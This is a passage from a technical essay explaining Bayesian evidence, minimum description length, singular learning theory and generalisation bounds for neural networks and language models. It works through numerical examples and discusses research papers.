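The fair coin has no parameters to average over, so its evidence is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For the coin of unknown bias, we use a uniform prior, under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Integrating over the bias gives an evidence of 1/[(n + 1) C(n, h)] for a sequence of n tosses with h heads, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n tosses. Minus the base-2 logarithm of this is 91.26 bits for 70 heads and 102.29 bits for 55, which equal the prequential totals.

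The two match because the probability of a whole dataset is the probability of the first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, and Laplace's rule gives the prediction under a uniform prior at each step. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) use the same decomposition in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* to interpret evidence as a cumulative score of how well a model predicts each item from the earlier ones.

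David MacKay, a physicist who brought these methods to neural networks in the early 1990s, split the evidence into a measure of fit and a penalty. Plotted against the bias, the probability of our 100 tosses is a narrow bump with its peak at 0.7. The area under the bump is roughly its height times its width. The height is the best-fit probability, 2⁻⁸⁸·¹³, and the width is √(2π × 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.115. Since the prior is spread over an interval of width 1,

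evidence ≈ best-fit probability × (posterior width / prior width).

The ratio of the posterior width to the prior width is the Occam factor. Here it adds log₂(1/0.115) = 3.12 bits, for a total of 91.25 bits, very close to the exact answer. The posterior width shrinks like 1/√n, so the added length grows like ½ log₂ n, which is the number of bits the two-part code uses to encode the parameter.

This penalty arises automatically because a model's probabilities for all possible datasets must add up to 1. With its uniform prior, the flexible model gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The fair coin gives exactly 55 heads a probability of 0.048, nearly five times as much, but it gives exactly 70 heads only 0.000023, over 400 times less than 1/101. The flexible model assigns more probability to results like 5, 70 and 95 heads, so it has less left for results near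 the middle.

Lotfi and colleagues discuss a historical example of the same effect. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a modified law of gravity. General relativity allowed almost no orbit other than the one they observed, and when William Jefferys and James Berger compared the theories in 1991, it had by far the highest Bayesian evidence.

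The complexity penalty in Bayesian evidence depends on how thinly a model spreads probability over possible datasets, which need not match its number of parameters. A model with many parameters can have high evidence if random draws from its prior often produce functions that could have generated the data.

### When the shortest code predicts badly

Both principles compare only the models that someone has included. Suppose 100 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The fair coin takes 100 bits and the coin of unknown bias takes 103, so both principles favour the fair coin. A model in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss, with uniform priors on its two parameters, would need only 12.3 bits. But we could not tell from comparing the first two models that this one was missing, and more alternating tosses would only strengthen the case for the fair coin over the coin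 of unknown bias.

The evidence also depends on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues consider data drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean, where the prior over the mean is also a bell curve. Once the prior is wide enough, widening it further hardly changes the predictions, because the data determine the mean, but the evidence keeps falling. By the formula for the Occam factor, each doubling of the prior's width lowers the log evidence by one bit for every parameter that the data determine. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions and have very different evidence.

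A model can also have high evidence and still predict poorly. One that gives probability 1 to the observed sequence of tosses has perfect evidence but predicts nothing. Lotfi and colleagues gave a less obvious example using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. They used a small neural network to set the average curve of the prior, and trained that network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model overfitted the data and made overconfident predictions away from them. A two-part code would reveal the problem only if its length also included the description of the prior.

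In a more troubling example, the model is good and the prior looks ordinary. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, the higher ones weaker. They compared a model that had all nine frequencies with one that had only the first three, using a prior that allowed every frequency to be equally strong. The three-frequency model had far higher evidence (log evidence of 53.8 against 28.9), despite missing part of the true curve. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better from about the 50th point onwards, but its evidence remained lower until there were 297 points.

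The delay occurs because the nine-frequency model predicts the first few points very badly, and those losses stay in the running score long after its predictions have improved. When Lotfi and colleagues changed the prior so that higher frequencies were expected to be weaker, the nine-frequency model predicted well with both small and large samples.

They conclude that evidence and generalisation are different quantities. Evidence measures how well the prior predicted all of the data, starting with no data, whereas accuracy on new cases depends on how well the fitted model will predict from now on. This seems right, and it also applies to MDL. The three-frequency model gave the shorter code for those 100 points, so it was the right choice for compressing them, even though it was the wrong choice for predicting the next point.

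Lotfi and colleagues also tested 25 image-recognition networks of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation became negative, though the networks' accuracy barely changed. Tuning the prior's width to maximise the evidence made the correlation positive again across all 25 networks, but not always within the simpler of the two network families.

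Their remedy is to score a model only on how well it predicts the later items. This conditional evidence was highest for the nine-frequency model, and it rose with accuracy across the image networks at every prior width, except for some of the largest networks, which were overconfident. But it is close to ordinary testing on held-back data, so it no longer gives the length of a code for the whole dataset.

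The image experiment is limited because nobody can compute the exact evidence for networks of this size. Lotfi and colleagues instead used the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a single bell-shaped bump around the trained weights. They point out that this method heavily penalises a network for having many weights, even if the function it computes is simple.

### Why counting weights fails

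Applying the coin's formula to a neural network gives absurd results. At ½ log₂ n bits per weight, describing a network with a million weights, trained on 60,000 images that each belong to one of ten classes, would take about 7.9 million bits. Listing all the labels without a model takes only about 200,000 bits, so MDL would rule out any such network, however well it predicted.

The formula assumes that every parameter matters separately, so that the loss rises like a bowl in every direction from a single best point. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular, because many different settings of the weights give the same function. For example, if the connection leaving a unit has weight zero, the weights on the connections entering it can take any value without changing the output. Sumio Watanabe used methods from algebraic geometry to develop singular learning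 theory for models like these.

A network with one hidden unit shows what changes. Its output for an input x is w₂ tanh(w₁x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero. If the true function is zero everywhere, the data are just noise around zero, and the network is exactly right whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. The best weights therefore form a cross instead of a single point, and near the cross the excess loss behaves like (w₁w₂)².

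Now let both weights range from −1 to 1 and ask what fraction of this square has an excess loss of at most ε. For an ordinary bowl, w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε, the answer is a disc that takes up a fraction πε/4. For (w₁w₂)² ≤ ε, it is a cross with thin, curving arms. Integrating over the square gives a fraction of

√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

When the tolerance ε is 0.0001, the disc fills 0.008% of the square and the cross fills 5.6%. Specifying the disc therefore takes 13.6 bits, and specifying the cross takes 4.2. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter requires another 6.6 bits for the disc and 2.8 for the cross.

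### The learning coefficient

For any loss that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, the volume of nearly optimal weights follows the same pattern as the tolerance shrinks:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so it has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular model has a smaller λ.

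This volume determines the evidence. After n examples, weights with excess loss K have a probability lower than the best weights by a factor of about e⁻ⁿᴷ, so those with K well above 1/n contribute little. The evidence is therefore roughly the best-fit probability times V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion, which Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state with its full conditions:

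−ln(evidence) = n × loss + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded.

Here "loss" is the average loss on the data at the best weights. The conditions include independent examples from a fixed source and a bounded region of weights. With λ = ½ and m = 1, the expansion gives the same ½ log n term as for the coin.

Unlike a parameter count, λ also depends on the true function. Suppose that function is 0.5 tanh(0.8x). Only two settings of the weights now give the right output, and they differ only in the signs of both weights. The loss rises quadratically in every direction around each setting, so λ = 1. With 10,000 examples, the leading term λ log₂ n is 6.6 bits for the zero function and 13.3 bits for the curve, so learning the simpler function takes fewer bits with the same two weights.

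Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into an explicit two-part code. The sender and receiver choose a finite set of reference distributions so that every distribution the network can express lies within ε of one of them. They give the shortest codewords to the reference distributions that occupy the largest volume of weights. The tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, for the same reason that the coin's bias needed only limited precision. If the network can express the true distribution, the total code length exceeds the ideal by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded amount.

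In this code, a function is simple if we can specify its weights imprecisely and still compute it correctly. The architecture determines the description language, much as the universal machine does for Kolmogorov complexity. A different architecture gives functions different volumes in weight space and may change which of two functions is simpler. Choosing the network does at least fix the measure before any training, so it meets the requirement that the code be chosen before anyone sees the answer.

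### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. Researchers estimate a local version, which describes the volume of good weights near the ones that training found. They start from the trained weights w* and move at random to nearby weights, with a pull towards lower loss and another pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the nearby weights − loss at w*),

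where β sets how strongly the random moves favour low loss. In a regular model with d weights, the average rise in loss is d/(2nβ), so the formula returns d/2. If the loss is flat in many directions, it rises less and the estimate is smaller.

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how far they could compress the openly released Pythia language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and, for snapshots from many stages of training, looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Their theory implies that the bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated rise. Over a large part of training, the smallest workable number of values rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). Models with larger estimates were also harder to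 compress by other methods.

The result is some evidence that the estimates track a real property of the weights, since the two measurements work quite differently. However, the straight-line fits leave out some of the snapshots, and both quantities rise during training, which alone would make them correlated. A tolerated rise of 0.5 is also far from the limit of tiny tolerances that the theory describes. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to settings such as β and probably differ from the true values. The experiment also does not test whether networks with smaller coefficients generalise better.

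### Programs with the same output

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) connects two measures of simplicity, program length and the learning coefficient, by placing discrete Turing machines in a continuous space, as weights already are. An ordinary machine's table specifies exactly what to write, which state to enter and which way to move in each situation. In the noisy version, each entry is a probability distribution, and a universal machine draws a fresh sample each time it consults the entry. The machine's average loss on a set of examples is then a smooth function of these probabilities. Each ordinary machine that solves the problem is a lowest point of that function and has its own local learning coefficient, λ.

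Two machines that give the same answers can have different coefficients λ. If a machine corrects its own errors as it runs, a small chance of misreading its table does little harm, so the loss is flatter around that machine. This limits how large its λ can be. After n examples, the posterior probability near the solution with the lower λ, relative to the other, grows roughly in proportion to n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient lower by 1 therefore increases a solution's relative posterior probability by a factor of about 10,000.

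This cannot be a preference for shorter programs, because all the machines in the comparison have the same number of symbols and states, and so tables of the same size. The posterior also distinguishes between different ways of computing the same answers, which no measure defined only on functions could do. The machines have to agree only on inputs that can occur in the data, so choosing between them may also determine how the learner extrapolates to other inputs. Murfet and Troiani note that the geometry depends on the choice of universal machine, the way they add the noise and the number of steps each machine may run. Their measure is therefore relative to a language, much as Solomonoff's is.

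The posterior can also favour a slightly wrong machine for a time. Suppose its loss is higher than the right machine's by 0.01 per example, and its coefficient λ is lower by 5. After n examples, its disadvantage is 0.01n and its advantage is 5 ln n, so if we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior favours it until there are about 4,170 examples. Murfet and Troiani expect the smaller terms to matter for programs, so they regard λ as a starting point for a theory of which machines the posterior favours.

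Troiani and Murfet's 2026 paper links λ directly to the Solomonoff prior. They build a Turing machine that imitates Bayesian inference with a given model. The machine uses coin tosses to choose a small region of the parameter space, in proportion to its prior probability, and samples the first item of data from the model at the centre of that region. Before each later item, it narrows the region enough to keep the error in the log-probability of item t to at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 nats (about 2.4 bits), however many items there are.

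The Solomonoff prior includes this machine, at a cost equal to the length of its code. The regret bound for mixtures then shows that Solomonoff's total loss is at most

n × loss + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a constant,

on data that meet Watanabe's conditions. The constant pays for describing the model and its prior, which for a neural network means the architecture and not the trained weights. So a network with billions of weights can still compete as a short explanation, if its λ is small. The bound runs in one direction only. A program that has nothing to do with the network may describe the same data in far fewer bits, so the theorem does not make λ and Kolmogorov complexity the same measure.

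These results all concern a Bayesian posterior or a code built from it. They do not show whether ordinary training ends up where the posterior is concentrated.

### Description-length objectives for transformers

If short descriptions are desirable, one could train a network to minimise its description length directly. The difficulty is choosing the code for the weights. A code that gives rounded weights short descriptions, for example, will not shorten the description of a network whose weights follow some other pattern.

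Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for codes that can capture every computable pattern using transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than the shortest under any other two-part code. No finite transformer can achieve this, but they prove that some families of codes for transformers approach it as the number of layers and the length of the input grow.

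In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine. The weights for extra symbols placed before the input encode a program, and the remaining weights act as an interpreter that runs it. A prior can then assign the program's weights a description length equal to the program's length in bits. The guarantee has the same weakness as the invariance theorem: it allows a constant that becomes unimportant only when the data are complex enough. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the guarantee concerns the shortest description that exists, which a practical method may not find.

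For practical use, they devised an objective that ordinary training methods can try to minimise. It assigns each weight a range of acceptable values and uses fewer bits when the range is wide, just as the coin's bias took fewer bits to state roughly. The prior on the weights is a mixture of several bell curves, adjusted during training, so weights that cluster around a few shared values take fewer bits to describe. They proved that this objective also has the guarantee in the limit.

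Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers with standard training often learn parity for the string lengths they have seen but fail on others. To evaluate the objective separately from the search, Shaw and colleagues also used a compiler to set a transformer's weights directly so that it computed parity correctly.

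When training started from the hand-set weights, the network took about 870 bits to describe, fitted the training data perfectly and got every string outside the training range right. When training started from random weights with the same objective, the network also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but it took about 2.8 million bits to describe and scored 60.4% outside the training range. Standard training, whose objective had no description-length term, scored 56.4% outside that range.

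The objective favoured the general solution, giving it a model description length more than 3,000 times shorter than the poor one's, but training did not find the general solution. In a simpler test, where a small network had to learn to copy its input, the bell curves in the prior merged into one during training. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this merging, which removed the reward for clustering, is part of the problem. The evidence comes from small artificial tasks, and someone who already knew the answer built the good solution.

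Existing training methods may already favour short programs to some extent. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for a kind of transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function grows with the length of the shortest program for it. This result too describes the best possible weights. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that a Bayesian posterior based on the usual Gaussian priors over weights would not resemble one based on Solomonoff's prior.

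## What a short description guarantees about test error

Statistical learning theory gives bounds on how often a model will be wrong about new cases. Choosing the model that compresses the data best does not by itself give such a bound. The theory assumes that the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source, whatever that source is. It then bounds the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a function's error on the training data and its expected error on new data. The oldest bounds depend on the whole class of functions that a learner chooses from, while later ones depend on the number of bits used to describe the function it chose.

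### Guarantees for small classes

Suppose someone picks a function before seeing any data and then tests it on m random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on the examples by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). With 50,000 examples, the excess is below 0.0055 with probability 95%.

A learner looks at the data first and picks a function that fits, and that function may fit only by luck. In a class of N functions, luck has N chances. We can allow for this by giving each function a failure probability of δ/N, so that the probability of any failure in the class is at most δ. This step is called the union bound. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δ/N gives a gap of at most

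√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every function in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it does not matter how the learner chooses between them. For the 361 straight lines modulo 19, with δ = 0.05, 445 random examples are enough to bring the bound on the gap between training and test error below 0.1. The rival class that contains f₂ also has 361 functions, so it has the same guarantee. With only three examples the bound is 1.22, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

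For infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces ln N. The best known is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate classification with a shopper who plots mangoes by colour and softness and draws a straight line between good ones and bad ones. Such lines can divide three suitably placed mangoes in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is not a substitute for VC dimension, since the curves sin(αx) have one parameter and infinite VC dimension. A fast enough wave can match any labels on as many suitably chosen points as we like.

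A small gap between training and test error does not guarantee a small test error, because the class may contain no function that fits the data. Vapnik addressed this with structural risk minimisation, in which the learner arranges several classes in order of capacity, such as lines, quadratics and cubics, and divides the allowed failure probability δ among them. It then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and the bound on the gap for its class. It chooses a cubic over a quadratic only if the cubic lowers the training error by more than it raises the bound.

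### Random labels and double descent

An experiment with random labels showed that these guarantees do not cover large networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on those images and 85.75% on test images. When they trained it on random labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images, after only modestly longer training, but 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes.

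With random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 0.90. A bound that depends only on the class of functions has to be at least that large, and it is the same for the true labels, where the measured gap is 0.14. The effective capacity of the class, counting only the functions that training can reach, must also be high because the same training procedure reached functions that fit the random labels, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out.

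The networks also did not make the trade-off between fit and simplicity that structural risk minimisation requires. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the test accuracy to 89.05%, but the network generalised well without either. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their network. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a proof that training will fit the data may have no bearing on generalisation, because training also fits random labels.

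The difficulty is clearer when labels are noisy. If a tenth of all labels are random errors, no function can have a true error below 0.1, yet a network that fits every training label has zero training error. Its generalisation gap is therefore at least 0.1 however many examples it trains on, whereas uniform convergence would require the gap to approach zero.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent in how test error changes as models grow. The error first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts, and peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the model has essentially one way of fitting the data, noise included, so a preference for some fits over others can have no effect. Larger models can fit the same data in many ways, and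 their inductive bias determines which one they learn. Belkin and colleagues found double descent in decision trees and ensembles as well as neural networks, although Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the methods other than deep learning, a better measure of capacity restores the classical curve.

### The Occam bound

The union bound gave every function an equal share of the failure probability, but the shares can differ. Take any self-delimiting code for functions, fixed before the data arrive, and give a function with an L-bit codeword the share δ × 2⁻ᴸ. Since the quantities 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, the shares add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all functions at once,

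true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between training and test error for a 1,000-bit function is at most about 0.083. Quadrupling the length to 4,000 bits doubles this bound to 0.167. For a million-bit function the bound is 2.6, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example.

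The bound holds for every code. Suppose f₁(x) = x fits a thousand random examples modulo 19. The code that gives short codewords to straight lines guarantees an error of at most 0.07, while the code that favours the other 361 functions guarantees at most 0.17. If f₂, one of those other functions, fits the examples instead, the two figures swap. The guarantee comes from the scarcity of short codewords, so the user does not have to believe that simple functions are more often true.

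The formula also handles random labels correctly, which the class-based bounds failed to do. If a network fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, anyone who has the images can recover the labels by running the network. Its description must therefore average at least 166,000 bits under any code fixed beforehand. At that length the bound is above 1, as it should be for a function that has learned nothing.

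Fitting noisy labels exactly weakens the bound, because the function's description must then encode which labels are wrong. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples in two classes, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Recording which ones takes about 23,500 bits, so for a function that fits them all, the bound on test error typically can't be below 0.40. A sharper bound, for functions with no training errors, gives 0.28. The function's true error might be close to 0.10. An Occam bound can therefore show that the function does better than chance, which is 0.5, but not that fitting the wrong labels did no harm.

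### PAC-Bayes and the volume of good weights

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, avoid paying for needless precision in the weights by considering a randomised network, whose weights are a fresh draw from some distribution Q at every prediction. They replace the code length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average over Q of ln(Q(w)/P(w)), where P is a prior fixed in advance. For example, if P is uniform on an interval and Q is uniform on an eighth of it, the divergence is ln 8, which is three bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all distributions Q at once,

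kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

The kl on the left is the divergence between two coins whose biases are the two error rates. It is at least twice the square of the difference between those rates, which implies a square-root formula like the Occam bound. The kl version is much tighter when the training error is close to zero.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this theorem to obtain a meaningful bound for networks with far more weights than examples. The networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images. After training a network in the ordinary way, they placed a bell curve around each weight and used gradient descent to adjust the curves' centres and widths to make the bound as small as possible. Widening a curve lowers the divergence but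 eventually makes the network fit the data worse. The prior was another set of bell curves, centred on the random weights from which training had started, which is allowed because those weights do not depend on the data.

| Network with 600 hidden units | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error after ordinary training | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Test error after ordinary training | 0.018 | 0.508 |
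| Test error of the randomised network | 0.034 | 0.503 |
| KL(Q‖P) in nats | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the randomised network's error | 0.161 | 1.352 |

A divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits. The network has 471,000 weights, so picking it out from the alternatives took less than 0.02 bits per weight. By comparison, the best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million. Across six networks trained on the true labels, the largest with 2.4 million weights, the bounds on test error ranged from 0.161 to 0.223.

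These bounds are five to seven times the measured errors, and they apply to the randomised network, not the one that ordinary training produced. But they show that the trained weights lie in a large region of weights that fit the training data nearly as well. Dziugaite and Roy found no such region when they trained on random labels.

### Bounds for language models

Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss has no such limit because it may give the true token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If a tenth of the mixture is uniform over about 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits. Tokens in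 a text depend on each other, so the independent examples had to be whole documents, and there were too few documents to give a useful bound for a model with a long description.

The solution was to train a model whose description is short by construction. A fixed random start and a much shorter list of trainable numbers determined all the weights of a 124-million-weight GPT-2, so only that list needed describing. The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The model had a measured loss of 10.53 bits and often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was a useless 70.76.

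In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens are dependent, but the difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero at every step. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, applies to sums of such differences. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could compute bounds for models that people actually used, after rounding the weights to about two bits each.

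| Model | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 |

The largest model has the worst bound because its description is ten times as long as the smallest one's. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict from a table of short token sequences, to check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies. A chain that used the last four tokens had a bound of 22.4 bits, worse than guessing, because its table was so large. A GPT-2 restricted to the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

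Counting tokens limits the guarantee to new next tokens in contexts that the data already contain. Lotfi and colleagues reply that predicting these tokens still requires generalisation, because many tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracks the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This correlation is good evidence that the quantity is relevant, but it is not part of the theorem.

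Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, next proved a better bound that depends on the measured variation in the losses, so the main penalty is proportional to the description length per token instead of its square root. They studied models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At three bits per weight, the description takes about a ninth of a nat per token. Multiplying this by 11 nats, the loss of uniform guessing, gives a penalty of 1.2 nats. Mixing in uniform guesses adds about 0.5, and rounding and variation add the rest, for a total of about 1.8 nats on top of a training loss of around 2.

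In tests on the Pythia models, the parts of the bound due to rounding and variation shrank as the models grew, so the bound improved. But the largest part stayed constant, because the number of weights per token and the number of bits per weight were fixed. To show that this part should shrink too, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information training had transferred from the data to the weights. For each token, they took the model's loss when the token first appeared in training and subtracted the final model's loss on it, then added up the differences. The total is the extra length of a prequential code due to learning, and it does not depend on the number of weights. It grew roughly as the square root of model size, so a model four times larger, trained on four times the data, gained only about twice the information. The bound based on this estimate was still worse than the first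 for the models tested, but should become better at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

### Information about the data

A network can have a long description and contain little about its training data. If most of its random starting weights never change, for example, describing them takes many bits, but none of those bits came from the examples. In 2017, Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved a bound that counts only information about the data. For errors between 0 and 1, the average gap over repeated draws of the training set is at most

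√(I / 2m),

where I is the mutual information between the weights and the training set, in nats. If the weights hold 1,000 bits about 50,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.083, the same figure as for a 1,000-bit function. Since weights cannot hold more information than their description, I is never larger than the average code length.

This quantity is hard to use in practice. It depends on what the same training procedure would have produced from other training sets drawn from the same unknown source, so one trained network is not enough to measure it. It can also be infinite if training is deterministic and the data are continuous.

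The information bottleneck is a separate proposal about the signals inside a network. Naftali Tishby and colleagues suggested in 1999 that a good representation of an input keeps the information relevant to the label and discards the rest. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first learn to fit the labels and then, in a much longer phase, compress their representations of the inputs. They attributed generalisation to this compression.

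Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They observed the compression phase in networks whose units level off at extreme values, but generally not in networks with the rectified linear units that most practitioners used, even though these networks could generalise just as well. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added in 2019 that the true mutual information is typically infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, so the measured compression depended on how the experimenters had divided the signals into bins. This measured compression reflected the clustering of similar inputs. These findings remove most of the original evidence that compression of this kind causes generalisation. They do not affect Xu and Raginsky's bound, which concerns the information that the weights contain about the training set.

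### Limits on what any bound can do

Uniform convergence can fail even if we consider only the functions that training finds. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave an example in which a network learns to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. The trained network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, it misclassified nearly all of them. The moved points look like an ordinary random sample, yet a function that training can produce has a very high error on them despite its low true error. A bound that holds for all such functions at once must allow for this gap, which makes it nearly useless.

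Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that when learners can fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed from the training data and the chosen function can be tight for every learner and every data source. A version of the counting argument shows why. Suppose we draw a function h at random from all possible functions, use it to label the examples, and give them to a clairvoyant learner that returns h. Its true error is zero. Now suppose we label the examples the same way but give them to a guessing learner that returns a random function that fits them. Its error on unseen inputs is no better than chance. The training data and the returned function have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no bound computed from them can be low for the clairvoyant learner and high for the guesser. The Occam bound remains valid, but it is loose for the clairvoyant learner because a random function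 has a long description.

A tight bound must therefore rely on a specific property of the learner or the data, and the properties tried so far have a mixed record. In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 image networks and compared their generalisation gaps with more than 40 proposed measures of complexity. Several measures based on the size of the weights were larger for networks that generalised better, the opposite of what their theory would suggest. Measures of how far one can disturb the weights without raising the loss, which are close to the volumes in PAC-Bayes bounds, were among the most successful. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether explanations based on small generalisation gaps apply to practical networks.

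### Wilson's case that the puzzle is solved

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) takes a much more favourable view. Wilson, who co-authored all the language-model bounds above, argues that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds account for random labels, double descent and the success of oversized models, and did so long before anyone called for a rethinking of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had found a precise formal measure by which these networks are simple. Wilson proposes compressed size, which is small for networks trained on real labels and large for those trained on random ones, and can give quite tight bounds. A 2022 compression bound limits a network's error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with 95% probability.

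Wilson also argues that the phenomena are not peculiar to neural networks. He gives the example of a degree-150 polynomial trained with a heavier penalty on the coefficients of higher powers. It fits something close to a straight line to points that lie on one, but it also fits pure noise exactly. Its ability to fit anything and its preference for simple functions are together enough to explain the random-label experiment. Double descent appears in linear models too, and Wilson traces the first reports of it to Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. He says that in the second descent, larger models fit the data about as well as smaller ones and can be more compressible, so their bounds improve.

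This is a convincing reply to the claim that learning theory has no concept that separates networks that generalise from networks that memorise, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why networks generalise. Wilson's method for computing a bound is to train a network in any way and then measure the size of its compressed file. If the file is small and the training error is low, the network will do well on new data, but the calculation doesn't explain why training produced such a network. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and suggests that flat regions of the loss fill more of the space of weights as models grow. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements show that the weights contain little information but don't explain why.

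Ebtekar and colleagues object that a preference over an unlimited class of functions can ensure that some function fits the data, but it keeps the gap between training and test error small only if it suits the problem. The Occam bound is consistent with this. When the true function has a long description in the chosen code, the learner must return either a short function that fits badly or a long one for which the bound gives no useful guarantee.

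Even a good bound leaves much of a function's behaviour on new inputs undetermined. Suppose two 1,000-bit functions both fit all 50,000 examples. Each has an error of at most 0.083, so they may disagree on up to a sixth of new inputs, and the bound does not indicate which one training will return. The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. If the condition that makes a "saferous" function dangerous never arises in that source, the function can have a short description, no training errors and as strong a guarantee as one that is always safe.

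## Why random weights favour simple functions

A compression bound applies once someone has found a short description of a trained network, but it doesn't explain why training produced a network that has one. One proposed explanation is that simple functions take up most of the space of weights, so a training procedure could find one even if it didn't favour simplicity itself. This is based on the finding that when researchers set the weights at random, some functions turn up far more often than others, and the frequent ones tend to be simple.

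### The parameter-function map

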